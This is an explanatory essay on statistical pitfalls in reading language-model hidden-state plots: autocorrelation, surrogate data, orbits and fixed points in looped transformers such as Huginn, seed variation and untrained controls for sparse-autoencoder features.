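The statistician Udny Yule described the problem in a 1926 paper on "nonsense correlations". In one of his examples, the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate between 1866 and 1911. Both fell over those years. Using artificial series, Yule showed that unrelated series are often highly correlated when successive values depend on each other.

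We can estimate how much information remains. The lag-one autocorrelation of a series is the correlation between each value and the next. Let it be a for one series and b for the other, and suppose that each series depends on its past only through its latest value. For N independent observations of unrelated quantities, the variance of the correlation is about 1/N. For the two series it is about

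(1/N) · (1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + 2(ab)³ + …) = (1/N) · (1+ab)/(1−ab),

because chance agreements at one token partly carry over to the following ones. The effective sample size is therefore

N(1−ab)/(1+ab).

With 200 tokens and a = b = 0.9, the effective number of independent pairs is 200 × 0.19/1.81, or about 21. A correlation of 0.3 between 200 independent pairs of values would have a p-value of about 0.00002, meaning that unrelated quantities would rarely show a correlation this strong. With 21 pairs, the p-value is about 0.19, so the correlation is no longer statistically significant.

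The formula gives the full 200 if either series has no autocorrelation, since the two cannot then drift together. As a and b both approach 1, the result falls close to zero, and for random walks a longer recording doesn't help. Measuring more coordinates does not solve the problem either. *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2020) found that spurious relationships remain a serious problem in large sets of slowly changing economic series, including for PCA.

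### Choosing a curve after looking at all of them

People rarely plot only one coordinate. A model with 4,096 coordinates and 32 layers has 131,072 series, one for each coordinate at each layer, and a program can search them all for the one that best matches the steps of a calculation. Even if none is related to the calculation, we expect about 131 to pass a valid test at p < 0.001, and the best of them will look very convincing. The actual number can be well above or below 131, because neighbouring layers hold similar values and their series tend to pass or fail together.

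Ignoring autocorrelation makes this much worse. With 200 tokens, a test that assumes independence treats any correlation beyond about 0.23 as significant at p < 0.001. If the series and their target all have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, nearly 30% of the 131,072 unrelated series, or about 38,000, would pass this threshold by chance.

The simplest remedy is to choose the curve on one set of prompts and test it on another. A researcher might search all 131,072 series on prompts such as 2\*3+1, write down the best coordinate, its layer and the predicted shape, and then test only that series on new prompts. If all 131 false finds were tested again at the same significance level, we would expect about 0.13 of them to pass. Each prompt has to go entirely into one set or the other. If tokens 1, 3 and 5 of a text go into the first set and tokens 2, 4 and 6 into the second, the two sets are nearly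 copies of each other. The researcher should also fit any PCA, scaling or clustering on the first set and leave it unchanged for the second.

New prompts don't remove confounds. For example, a coordinate that responds to plus signs will respond to them in new prompts too.

### Making artificial data for comparison

Surrogate data are artificial series that keep some properties of the real ones and lack the structure in question. They help when a formula like the one for effective sample size would be too crude, or when the analysis has several stages. The procedure is:

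1. Choose a number that measures the claimed feature, such as how closely a curve matches the expected timing of the intermediate result.
2. Decide which ordinary properties the artificial data should keep, and generate many sets, say 999.
3. Put every set through the whole analysis, including PCA and any search for the best coordinate.
4. Count the sets that score at least as high as the real data, add 1, and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

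Leaving the search out of step 3 would bring back the selection problem, because a curve chosen from 131,072 would then be compared with unselected artificial curves.

Circular shifts are the easiest surrogates to make. We move one series along by a random number of tokens and wrap the end around to the beginning. In a series of 200 tokens, a shift of 57 moves the value at token 1 to token 58 and the last 57 values to the front. The series keeps all its values and nearly all its smoothness, but loses its alignment with the other series. If both series depend on position in the text, the shift also removes this shared dependence, so an effect of position looks like a real relationship. Another problem is that a prompt like 2\*3+1= has too few tokens for more than a few shifts. In both cases it's better to exchange curves between prompts of the same form, so that every value keeps its position.

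Phase randomisation treats a series as a sum of waves. A Fourier transform gives each wave's size and its phase, which is where in its cycle the wave starts. We keep the sizes, draw new phases at random, and add the waves together again. The new series has the same average, variance and autocorrelation, but a bump at the equals sign, where many waves lined up, is usually gone. To randomise several coordinates together, we shift each frequency's phase by the same random amount in every coordinate, which preserves the correlations between them. The resulting values tend to follow a bell curve, so the method works badly for the extreme coordinates of language models. It also treats the end of the series as if it joined the beginning, which distorts a curve that climbs from start to finish.

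Other surrogates keep covariances across a whole data set. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes the method for recordings arranged by time, neuron and stimulus. For a language model, the equivalents would be token, coordinate and prompt. The researchers subtract the averages along each of these three, then compute the covariances between times, between neurons and between stimuli. They draw artificial data from the most random distribution that has the same averages and covariances in expectation. Each artificial data set is as smooth as the recordings and its neurons are as correlated, but the neurons have no further coordination.

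### The dispute over rotations in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists developed this last method during a long argument about plots that closely resemble those of language models. In 2012, Mark Churchland, John Cunningham, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. When they projected the whole population's activity onto a plane, its path rotated in the same direction for different reaches. According to a Simons Foundation history (2020), this result popularised the idea of the motor cortex as a rotating system, but also met the objection that rotations are a trivial consequence of neurons firing in a consistent order.

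Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, make that objection in detail. If one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle. Any population whose members peak one after another will likewise trace a curve. Churchland's method, jPCA, takes the first six principal components and fits the equation

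dX/dt = MX

to them, where X is the state and M is a matrix that allows only rotation. It then plots the plane with the strongest rotation. Such a fit always gives the best rotation it can find, so the picture doesn't tell us whether rotation describes the data well.

The 2012 recordings covered 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach, and Lebedev and colleagues found that the neurons peaked in much the same order across all of them. They also simulated 218 neurons, each peaking a millisecond after the one before it, with random strengths and no connection to movement. At first jPCA returned noise, because the simulated reaches were so similar that little remained after the program subtracted their average. Circles appeared when the simulated activity started earlier in half of the reaches than in the other half, but not when all the neurons peaked together. *Neuronal travelling waves explain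 rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* develops a similar explanation, based on waves of activity passing through the population.

By then, Elsayed and Cunningham had tested the rotations. In 2017 they introduced the surrogates that preserve covariances across times, neurons and conditions. As *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains, the worry was that an experimenter can find almost any pattern by chance in data this complex, and the test checks whether simpler features would be enough to produce it. The equation fitted the motor cortex recordings better than it fitted the surrogates, so smoothness and correlations alone did not explain the result.

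I don't think this refutes Lebedev and colleagues, because the two sides were testing different explanations. According to *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, the surrogates keep the covariances across neurons, conditions and time but not the interactions between them. A consistent firing order, in which different neurons peak at different times, is such an interaction. The surrogates therefore lack it, and recordings with only a sequence of peaks could also pass the test. Passing shows that the recordings contain something beyond the preserved statistics, but not that the rotation generates the movement. In simulations with a model arm, rotations appeared even in networks without recurrent connections, which suggests that feedback from the limb can also produce them.

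Failing the test can be just as hard to interpret. The study on feedback controllers found significant rotations in neurons, but they were no longer significant when the number of neurons was reduced to match the few muscles measured. Someone who applies such a test to five coordinates of a language model may likewise find nothing because five are too few.

### Token paths that a simple formula can imitate

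Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, found simple statistical structure in the paths of a language model. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of pieces of 50 tokens and ran them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates. For each piece they recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer. The paths therefore run through the layers, not along the text. They formed a tight bundle around a common route, and Sarfati and colleagues approximated them by

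x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ).

Here x(t) is the state after layer t, and τ is the number of layers to look ahead. The matrices R rotate the cloud of states, Λ stretches it, and w is random noise. The noise follows a bell curve with an average of zero, and its variance grows by about 20% per layer. It represents everything that the rotation and stretch leave out, since the language model itself involves no chance at this stage.

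Simulated clouds closely matched the real ones, and a linear classifier could not tell predicted states from true ones. But the formula guarantees part of this agreement. Sarfati and colleagues calculated R and Λ from the recorded clouds at both layers to give the first cloud the orientation and spread of the second. For the prompts used in the calculation, the clouds will therefore match in orientation and spread even if individual states end up in the wrong places. The regular behaviour of the noise is more informative, because the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

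When Sarfati and colleagues fed GPT-2 random tokens, the paths clustered around a similar route, so the common route doesn't depend on meaningful text. A linear classifier could still separate these paths from those of real text at every layer. An untrained copy of GPT-2 behaved differently, so training shapes the route. They found much the same pattern in Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3.2, except at the last layer of Mistral and Llama 3.2. They suspect fine-tuning caused the exception, but I would first check whether the software had already normalised the hidden state at that layer.

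Sarfati and colleagues themselves suggest that the meaning of a text may lie in how its path deviates from the common route. This seems very likely for arithmetic. The prompts 2\*3+1= and 2\*4+1= would follow nearly the same route, and much of the difference between their intermediate results, 6 and 8, could be in the part the formula treats as noise.

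## Do loops and fixed points across recursion steps show reasoning?

Loops and fixed points do not show reasoning by themselves, because repeating the same operation tends to make a state settle, circle or drift, whatever the operation is for. A looped model applies the same layers at every recursion step, unlike a random walk, which takes a new random step each time. The model's paths can therefore look orderly even before training, and readers can easily mistake that order for a procedure the model has learned.

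### What the plots of Huginn show

Geiping and colleagues made their heat map of Huginn using an unsafe request, which the model goes on to refuse. They were surprised that tokens settle at different speeds, since training used the same number of steps for every token in a text.

In the paper's PCA plots, many tokens' paths converge to a fixed point. The token "3" in a maths problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette" soon enters an orbit, as words such as "makes" and "thinks" often do. Other tokens, such as "wrong" in the unsafe request, drift steadily, and the paper calls these "sliders".

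The paper suggests that a slider could count steps and that orbits "could" serve a similar purpose to the periodic patterns found earlier in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic. One caption makes a stronger claim, that Huginn "has learned to use complex patterns" to handle arithmetic and deliberation. But no experiment in the paper disturbs an orbit or a slider to see whether the answer changes.

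The paper's tests show that the repeated layers improve Huginn's answers and that the shapes are reproducible, but not that the shapes are how the model reasons. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Huginn solved nothing with one recursion step and between 35% and 42% with 32 steps, depending on how strictly the grading matched answers. It also remained stable far beyond its usual depth. Its accuracy on a set of hard school science questions was 37.9% at 32 steps and 37.4% at 1,024. The same fixed points, orbits and drifts appeared from several random starting states.

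One of their results counts against treating slow settling as a sign of more reasoning. They let Huginn stop as soon as its next-token predictions barely changed between two steps. It took 3.5 more steps on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. Moral questions may require more reasoning from a model of this size, but they may also just leave more plausible ways to continue the sentence.

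### A spiral from a two-number rule

The same shapes appear in a system far too simple to reason. Take a state x of two numbers and repeat

x(t+1) = A x(t) + b,

where A rotates the state by 60 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.9, and b is a constant. The fixed point x\* satisfies x\* = A x\* + b. Subtracting this from the rule gives

x(t+1) − x\* = A (x(t) − x\*).

At every step, the state's displacement from the fixed point turns by 60 degrees and shrinks by 10%. The state therefore spirals inward, completing a turn every six steps. Its distance from the fixed point falls to 53% of the original after six steps, 28% after 12, and about 3% after 32. A plot of either coordinate is a fading wave with a period of six steps. Someone who expects a model to compute 6 and then 7 could easily interpret the first two peaks as those two computations.

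The path can even depend on the problem. Suppose the vector b contains the three digits of a\*b+c. Then 2\*3+1 and 2\*4+1 give different paths and different fixed points. But every coordinate of the fixed point is a weighted sum of the digits, and no weighted sum equals a\*b+c for all digits. So the system settles on a different state for each problem without ever computing the product.

Small changes to A produce the other shapes. If A rotates the displacement without shrinking it, the state circles forever, which is an orbit. If A shrinks the displacement by 1% per step without rotating it, the state moves along a straight line and has covered only 28% of the distance to the fixed point after 32 steps, which looks like a slider.

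Rotation should also be expected in a large system. A random 5,280 by 5,280 matrix, the size that matches Huginn's width, with values drawn independently from a bell curve, has on average only about 58 directions that it merely stretches, shrinks or flips. In the remaining dimensions, it combines stretching or shrinking with rotation in a plane. Over repeated steps, the components that shrink fastest soon disappear, so a path through thousands of dimensions can end as a simple spiral.

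A looped model's layers are nonlinear, but near a fixed point a smooth nonlinear rule behaves almost like a linear one. The Jacobian then plays the role of A. This matrix describes how the next state responds to small changes in the current one. Its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, sets the long-run rate of growth or decay (0.9 in the example). *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows mathematically that the influence of the starting state fades exponentially if the spectral radius is below 1. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) reports that looped networks rotate their states substantially even with random weights, and that the size and direction of the rotation differ between random initialisations of one architecture.

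A given orbit may still be useful. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found that in puzzle-solving models, removing a slowly fading oscillation close to the solution made the state settle sooner without changing the output. Suppressing it earlier made performance worse. The oscillation has the same shape in both cases, so we can't tell from its shape whether removing it would hurt performance.

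### Three models that settle and one that drifts

The most thorough study of these paths in language models is Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues' *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026). They ran four looped models on 256 randomly chosen GSM8K problems, for 128 recursion steps each, and measured how far the state after each layer was from its value at the last step. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one all settled quickly. The fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

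Distance to the last recorded state can make a state appear to settle when it hasn't, because the distance has to reach zero at step 128 however the state moves. Even a random walk gets closer to its own endpoint, but slowly, with about 87% of the starting distance typically remaining after 32 of 128 steps. The three models that settled approached their last recorded states much faster.

Step size can also be misleading. Ouro's steps became very small, but its state never settled. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but if they all point in the same direction, their sum grows without limit.

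In their standard set-up, Blayney and colleagues gave the models each question together with its reference solution, so the states settle while the model reads a problem that has already been solved. States also settle when models read ordinary text. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that, on 1,000 text sequences, the states and attention patterns of Huginn and four Parcae models changed less with each step. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) describes the same trend in the keys and values that Huginn stores for later tokens, and attributes it to reusing the same weights.

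Blayney and colleagues also prove that when the whole loop reaches a fixed point, every layer inside it reaches one of its own. Let the loop consist of layers B₁ to Bₖ, and let X be a state that one full pass leaves unchanged:

Bₖ(… B₂(B₁(X)) …) = X.

Apply B₁ to both sides and write Y for B₁(X). Then

B₁(Bₖ(… B₂(Y) …)) = Y.

So Y is a fixed point of the loop that starts at the second layer, and the same argument works for the other layers. X and Y can be different points. In a model with four repeated layers, the state can keep cycling through four different points even after the loop has settled completely.

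If the state returns to the same point after every recursion step, a plot with one point per step would show a dot, and a plot with one point per layer would show a closed cycle. The difference comes from where the software records the state. Blayney and colleagues show a neat cycle of this kind in the converted Llama, although the text, "Hello! I've been well. I hope that you're doing well," contains no problem to solve.

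### Why untrained networks settle

To separate the effects of design from those of training, Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped networks with random weights, using the normalisation arrangements of Huginn, Ouro and the converted models. They tested each arrangement with and without input injection, which feeds the encoded text into the loop at every recursion step, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Most arrangements settled at a fixed point with injection, but none did without it. Ouro's arrangement was unstable in both cases. Because these networks were untrained, a fixed point alone is not evidence of learned reasoning.

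Input injection corresponds to the constant b in the two-number example. For models that don't normalise the running sum, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R,

where e is the encoded text and R collects the nonlinear parts. Without injection, A simply passes the old state on at full strength, so its spectral radius is exactly 1 and nothing in the linear part pulls the state towards a fixed point. With injection, the model combines the old state and the text through a matrix of learned weights. At the start of training these weights are small random numbers, and for a common way of choosing them the spectral radius of A is about 0.82 in a wide network. The linear part then forgets the starting state, while e keeps supplying the text.

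This explanation is partial because it leaves out R, and it doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the running sum. But Geiping and colleagues wanted Huginn to reach the same end state from any starting state. They chose input injection and random starting states because earlier work had found that these stabilise the loop and help it converge in this way.

One of the untrained arrangements normalised the input to each layer but not the running sum, and had no input injection. It looked as if it had settled because the cosine similarity between its states and the last one was high, but the states kept growing. For example, a state that equals (t, 1) at step t moves a distance of 96 between steps 32 and 128, yet the cosine between those two states is 0.9997 because both point almost entirely along the first axis. A plot of cosines should therefore come with a plot of lengths.

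Untrained networks can also oscillate. When Blayney and colleagues increased the number of layers to 16, some randomly initialized networks with input injection oscillated instead of settling. In a trained model, the same kind of motion might be mistaken for deliberation.

### How often orbits occur

Blayney and colleagues also counted the orbits and sliders. They took the state of every token in the GSM8K test questions after each of 128 recursion steps, computed its cosine similarity with the final state, and sorted the resulting curves by a fixed procedure. Nearly all of Huginn's tokens settled:

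| Text before the question | Tokens that did not settle | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long description of a thoughtful assistant | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |

Geiping and colleagues used the long description for their orbit plots. It tells Huginn to act as an assistant "who embodies careful thought and deliberation". It made unsettled tokens about seven times as common as they were with no introduction. Padding of equal length had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. In the converted Llama, the share of unsettled tokens rounded to 0.00% under all four conditions.

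These figures make it unlikely that Huginn relies on large orbits for arithmetic in general, since GSM8K questions are full of numbers and more than 99% of the questions contain no unsettled token unless the long description comes first. The figures are weaker evidence against small orbits. A token counts as settled if at least 90% of its states have a cosine of 0.95 or more with the final one, so a state could circle indefinitely within about 18 degrees of the final state and still count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at the curves and warn that the exact percentages depend on them. With other thresholds, orbits and sliders were still rare and still more common after the long description.

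For the question with the largest orbit, the share of attention heads that focus on the first token varied somewhat as the state circled, but the other attention measures stayed broadly the same. This makes it less likely that the orbit passes through different stages of a calculation, though these measures are coarse averages that could miss a change in a single number.

### What depends on training

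Besides input injection, the training method can determine whether a looped model stays near a fixed point when it runs for longer than usual. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained looped models with five recursion steps in two ways. One method adjusted the weights by tracing errors back through all five steps, and the other traced them back through only the last two. When the models then ran for 64 steps, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25% with the first method and by at most 2% with the second.

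Blayney and colleagues found that design had a similar effect in trained models. They trained small Parcae-style models in which a number ρ determines how much of the old state the linear part keeps. At ρ = 1 the state kept growing, and prediction error rose once the model ran for more steps than it was trained on. At ρ = 0.25 both stayed steady. So stability has a practical benefit, but Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling at a fixed point helps or restricts a model on reasoning tasks.

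Training also affects what the layers do within each pass. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In the converted Llama, the pattern over one pass closely followed that of an ordinary Llama, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.81 for Parcae, when compared with a version trained to make a single pass, and 0.47 for Ouro. For Huginn it was −0.24, so Huginn had settled into a cycle that did not resemble the ordinary model's.

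The content of Huginn's states also changes across recursion steps. Blayney and colleagues trained probes on the states to pick the right answers to school science questions. The probes' accuracy rose substantially over roughly the first ten steps, then levelled off. This is better evidence of useful computation than any of the paths, because the probes test what the states contain, whereas a plot of distances could look the same even if the probes had learned nothing.

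### Small steps within a loop, large steps between loops

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) propose a more modest reading, that loops make fine adjustments to the state and moving from one group of layers to the next makes coarser ones. They trained a 12-layer model, similar in size to the smallest version of GPT-2, with three separate loops: layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Within each loop, the steps shrank quickly over the first five to ten repetitions. The state moved much further between loops.

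The step sizes are measured, but calling the shrinking steps "refinement" is an interpretation. A loop that pulls its state towards a fixed point takes smaller and smaller steps whether or not they improve anything. The larger jumps occur where the model switches to different weights, and the fresh random noise fed into each loop may also make those jumps larger.

Pappone and colleagues also measured the angle between successive steps. In later stages of training, its cosine settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, which they describe as increasingly orthogonal steps that capture fine structure. But these cosines correspond to angles of about 49 to 60 degrees, well short of a right angle. The two-number spiral gives almost the same result, because each step is the previous one turned by 60 degrees and shortened by 10%, so the cosine is always 0.5. The change over training is still a real finding about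 their model, but we can explain the final angle without referring to language.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence is observational, comes from a single small model and averages over tokens. Its most useful result is a rule for stopping early, which the researchers could test on the model's predictions.

### When stopping early is safe

A convergence plot shows how much the state still changes, and engineers can use this to save computation. But the step size alone doesn't show how far the state is from its fixed point. If the state approaches in a straight line and each step is 90% as long as the last, the remaining distance is nine times the latest step, so a state that just changed by 1% can still have 9% to go. In the spiral, the remaining distance is only about as long as the latest step, because successive steps partly cancel.

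Pappone and colleagues stop the loop when the difference between successive steps has been small twice in a row. As they loosened the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01, the time per token fell from about 580 to 360 milliseconds while perplexity hardly changed. With a rule based on step size alone, quality began to fall above a threshold of 0.001. They attribute the advantage to how their rule responds to rotation. But when a path turns by 60 degrees at each step, the difference between two equal steps is exactly as long as the steps, so the two rules measure nearly the same thing. Some of the advantage may come from requiring two small values in a row, which their description of the step-size rule does not include. Their rule would also stop the loop too early if the state were drifting in a straight line at constant speed, because the difference between steps would be zero while the state was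 still moving.

For Huginn, Geiping and colleagues compared several rules by their effect on GSM8K accuracy, using a version of the model with averaged weights:

| Stop when | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All steps are complete | 46.6% |
| The state changes by less than 0.03 | 46.1–46.8% |
| The predictions change by less than 0.0005 (KL divergence) | 44.4–44.8% |
| The top-ranked token has stayed the same for 10 steps | 41.9% |
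| The top-ranked token has stayed the same for 5 steps | 26.5–30.9% |

Unlike the top-ranked token, the change in the hidden state was a good guide to whether the computation had finished. The top-ranked token can apparently stay the same for several steps and then change, so the hidden state contains information about unfinished computation that the token lacks. A convergence plot is useful for this, but showing that required a check against the answers.

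Near a fixed point, a model can also work without a record of how it got there. Huang and colleagues report that keeping only the keys and values from the last recursion step barely affects Huginn's GSM8K accuracy, but Ouro's collapses. They also trained a smaller network to predict the final state directly, and used it instead of the loop to read prompts. Average scores on several benchmarks fell by 1.0 to 4.5 points. The model still looped when it wrote its answer, so the experiment doesn't show that recursion is unnecessary. But if a network can approximate the final state with such a small drop in scores, the turns in the path to that state are unlikely to be steps that every solution requires.

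*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes fixed points as states that "signify the completion of the reasoning process". But a fixed point is only a state that another step leaves unchanged. The states of nearly all Huginn's tokens settle, yet the model answers fewer than half of the GSM8K questions correctly even at its best. A model can produce the same convergence plot whether it settles on 8 or 7 as the answer to 2\*3+1.

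## Would another seed or an untrained network give the same picture?

Another seed often gives the same overall picture with different details, and sometimes an untrained network does too. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so changing it changes every random choice. Researchers can compare seeds to test whether a picture depends on chance, and use an untrained network, whose weights are random, to test whether it depends on anything the model has learned. A picture can pass one check and fail the other. For example, the untrained looped networks of Blayney and colleagues settled at fixed points on average over five seeds.

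### Four sources of randomness

Chance can enter a plot of hidden states in four places:

| Source | What changes | What a repeat tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The text that the model writes | Whether the shape of the curve belongs to one particular text |
| Starting state | The random numbers from which some looped models begin | Whether the path depends on where it started |
| Training seed | The initial weights and usually the order of the training text | Whether the feature belongs to the training method or to one network |
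| Analysis seed | UMAP layouts, K-means starting points, probes, splits of the data | Whether the feature is in the hidden states or comes from the analysis |

Not every claim needs all four kinds of repeat. Take the claim that one particular model forms a 6 while reading 2\*3+1=. The model samples only when it writes, so its hidden states for a given prompt are the same every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, unless it is a looped model with a random starting state. This claim therefore needs repeats over the analysis seed and, for a model like Huginn, over the starting state. A claim about what the model does while it writes out a solution also needs several sampled solutions. To claim that a whole type of model computes the product first, we need several training runs.

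The repeat that people most often skip is with another training seed, because it means training the model again. Plotting a thousand prompts describes one network precisely, but it can't show whether the same training with another seed would give the same picture. The repeats by Geiping and colleagues have this limit too, because they varied the starting state of only one trained model.

### Ten versions of the same model

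Researchers who can't afford to train models repeatedly can use runs that others have released. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Pythia now has ten runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run includes 154 saved copies of the model, the first saved before training began.

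Accuracy was similar across most runs of the same size, but the models often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each new run with the original on multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. On two sets of science questions, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If there are four options and chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option about 62% of the time.

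Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong default answers at that stage. So a result can repeat across seeds because the networks have not yet learned much.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers whose training error jumped and whose accuracy dropped. Someone who had trained only seed 3 or only seed 4 could not have known that the run was unusual.

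Rivière and Trott (2025) used the released runs in *Start Making Sense(s)*, a search for attention heads that link an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". One head in layer 3 stood out in the original 14-million-parameter model, and they then used all the model's seeds to repeat their analysis of how such attention develops during training. A head's number doesn't identify its counterpart in another seed, because heads in the same layer can swap places without changing the model's output. A researcher has to look for a head that does the same job.

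### Comparing networks whose coordinates do not match

The same problem affects hidden states. Coordinate 1,234 in one training run has no counterpart in another, so we can't overlay activation time series from two runs and expect them to agree. There are three common ways around this.

The simplest way to compare two networks is to use a summary statistic that doesn't depend on the axes, such as the length of a path, the angle between its steps, or the accuracy of a probe trained separately on each network. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven language tasks, including parts of speech and topic, and found similar results across seeds. The drawback of summary statistics is that very different paths can have the same length.

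We can also rotate one network's states onto the other's. Record both networks on the same tokens and put the states in the rows of two matrices, X and Y, after subtracting each coordinate's average. We then look for the rotation Q (again allowing reflections) that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖²,

the sum of squared differences. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the answer is Q = UVᵀ. After that, we can compare curves directly, but only on prompts that played no part in choosing Q.

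A third option is a similarity index, which gives a single score without matching any coordinates. A common one is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

This similarity score measures whether tokens that are close together in one network are also close in the other. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if we rotate either network's states or multiply them all by a constant.

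With few prompts, both rotation and CKA can make unrelated states look similar. Suppose each network has 1,024 coordinates and we record ten states of pure noise from each. The states in each set are nearly at right angles to one another, so the two sets have almost the same shape. A rotation can match them with less than 1% of the squared length left over, and CKA is about 0.99. Even with 1,000 random states, CKA would be about 0.5. A good baseline is the score after shuffling the rows of Y, so that each state is paired with the wrong prompt. CKA also gives the most weight to the directions with the most variation, so a few extreme coordinates can dominate it.

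### The same distinction in different words

Researchers can also compare seeds through the vocabulary, because all the Pythia models use the same tokens. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) subtracts the hidden state for one prompt from that for a closely matched prompt, then applies the output layer to the difference, much like the logit lens. In the model Phi-2, the difference between "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" gives words such as "fried" and "delicious", which rank below common function words in ordinary logit-lens readings of either prompt.

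To test whether such words are a stable code, Tuomi applied the method to five Pythia models with 410 million parameters, the original and seeds 1, 3, 6 and 7, using four contrasts: wonderful and terrible, hot and cold, tomorrow and yesterday, and French and Japanese. For each pair of models, Tuomi divided the number of tokens shared by their top-ten lists by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. The average was 0.08, which corresponds to one or two shared tokens out of ten. For the contrast between wonderful and terrible, one model's top tokens were "capturing" and "relaxation", and another's were "tail" and "tails".

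The distinction was much more stable. Tuomi measured how much more the difference raised words for the intended concept than words for its opposite. This margin was positive in all 20 combinations of model and contrast, ranging from 2.8 to 5.9. Tuomi therefore advises reading the distinction rather than the particular words. The same caution should apply to labels on a plot of hidden states. A direction that looks like "decision" because of its top-ranked words in one network may have completely different top-ranked words after another training run.

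The positive margins are limited evidence about computation. In three of the four contrasts, the prompts end in the words that differ, such as "hot" and "cold", and Tuomi recorded the hidden states at those words, so the input at that position already differed. In the fourth contrast, sentiment, the prompts all end in "I", so the information must have come from earlier in the sentence.

Van der Wal and colleagues changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches across the five models, though Tuomi describes the models as differing only in their initial weights. We therefore can't tell from the test which of the two changed the words. The sample includes seed 3, one of the two outliers, and the margin stayed positive even there, which makes the result somewhat stronger.

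### How to build an untrained control

An untrained control has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights, and it gets the same prompts and analysis. Researchers can make one in several ways, each suited to a different question.

We can reset every weight to a random value, as before training. If the picture stays the same, the architecture and the text are enough to produce it. We can also keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers above them, to see how much of the picture comes from the learned vectors for individual tokens. Or we can shuffle the trained weights within each layer's matrices, which keeps every value, including the extreme ones, but destroys their arrangement.

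The size of the weights matters too, because trained weights can be much larger or smaller than initial ones, which changes how far each layer moves the hidden state. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, therefore drew random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. On several measures, these networks were closer to the trained models than ordinary untrained ones were, so a comparison that doesn't match the size of the weights may overstate the effect of training.

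### Readable features in random networks

Heap and colleagues used these controls to test the features that sparse autoencoders find. They trained autoencoders on both trained and randomized Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A larger language model then described each feature, and they scored how well the description predicted which tokens activated the feature.

The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones. In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared. The scores fell to about chance. Readable features therefore depended more on each token having a consistent embedding than on the layers being trained.

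A short calculation shows why random layers can preserve such features. Suppose a hidden state x is a mixture of a few active features z, plus noise ε:

x = Dz + ε.

If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same features are still active, but WD mixes them instead of D. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks with nonlinear layers may make such structure sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their main result.

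One measure, how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In trained models the activity spread over more tokens in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe, and the embedding alone can provide it.

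The paper first appeared under the bolder title "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still cites it by that name. The current version stresses that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but that a high average score doesn't prove that they do. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for explained variance, another common measure. Its autoencoders explained about the same share of the variance in a trained 70-million-parameter Pythia model as in an untrained one.

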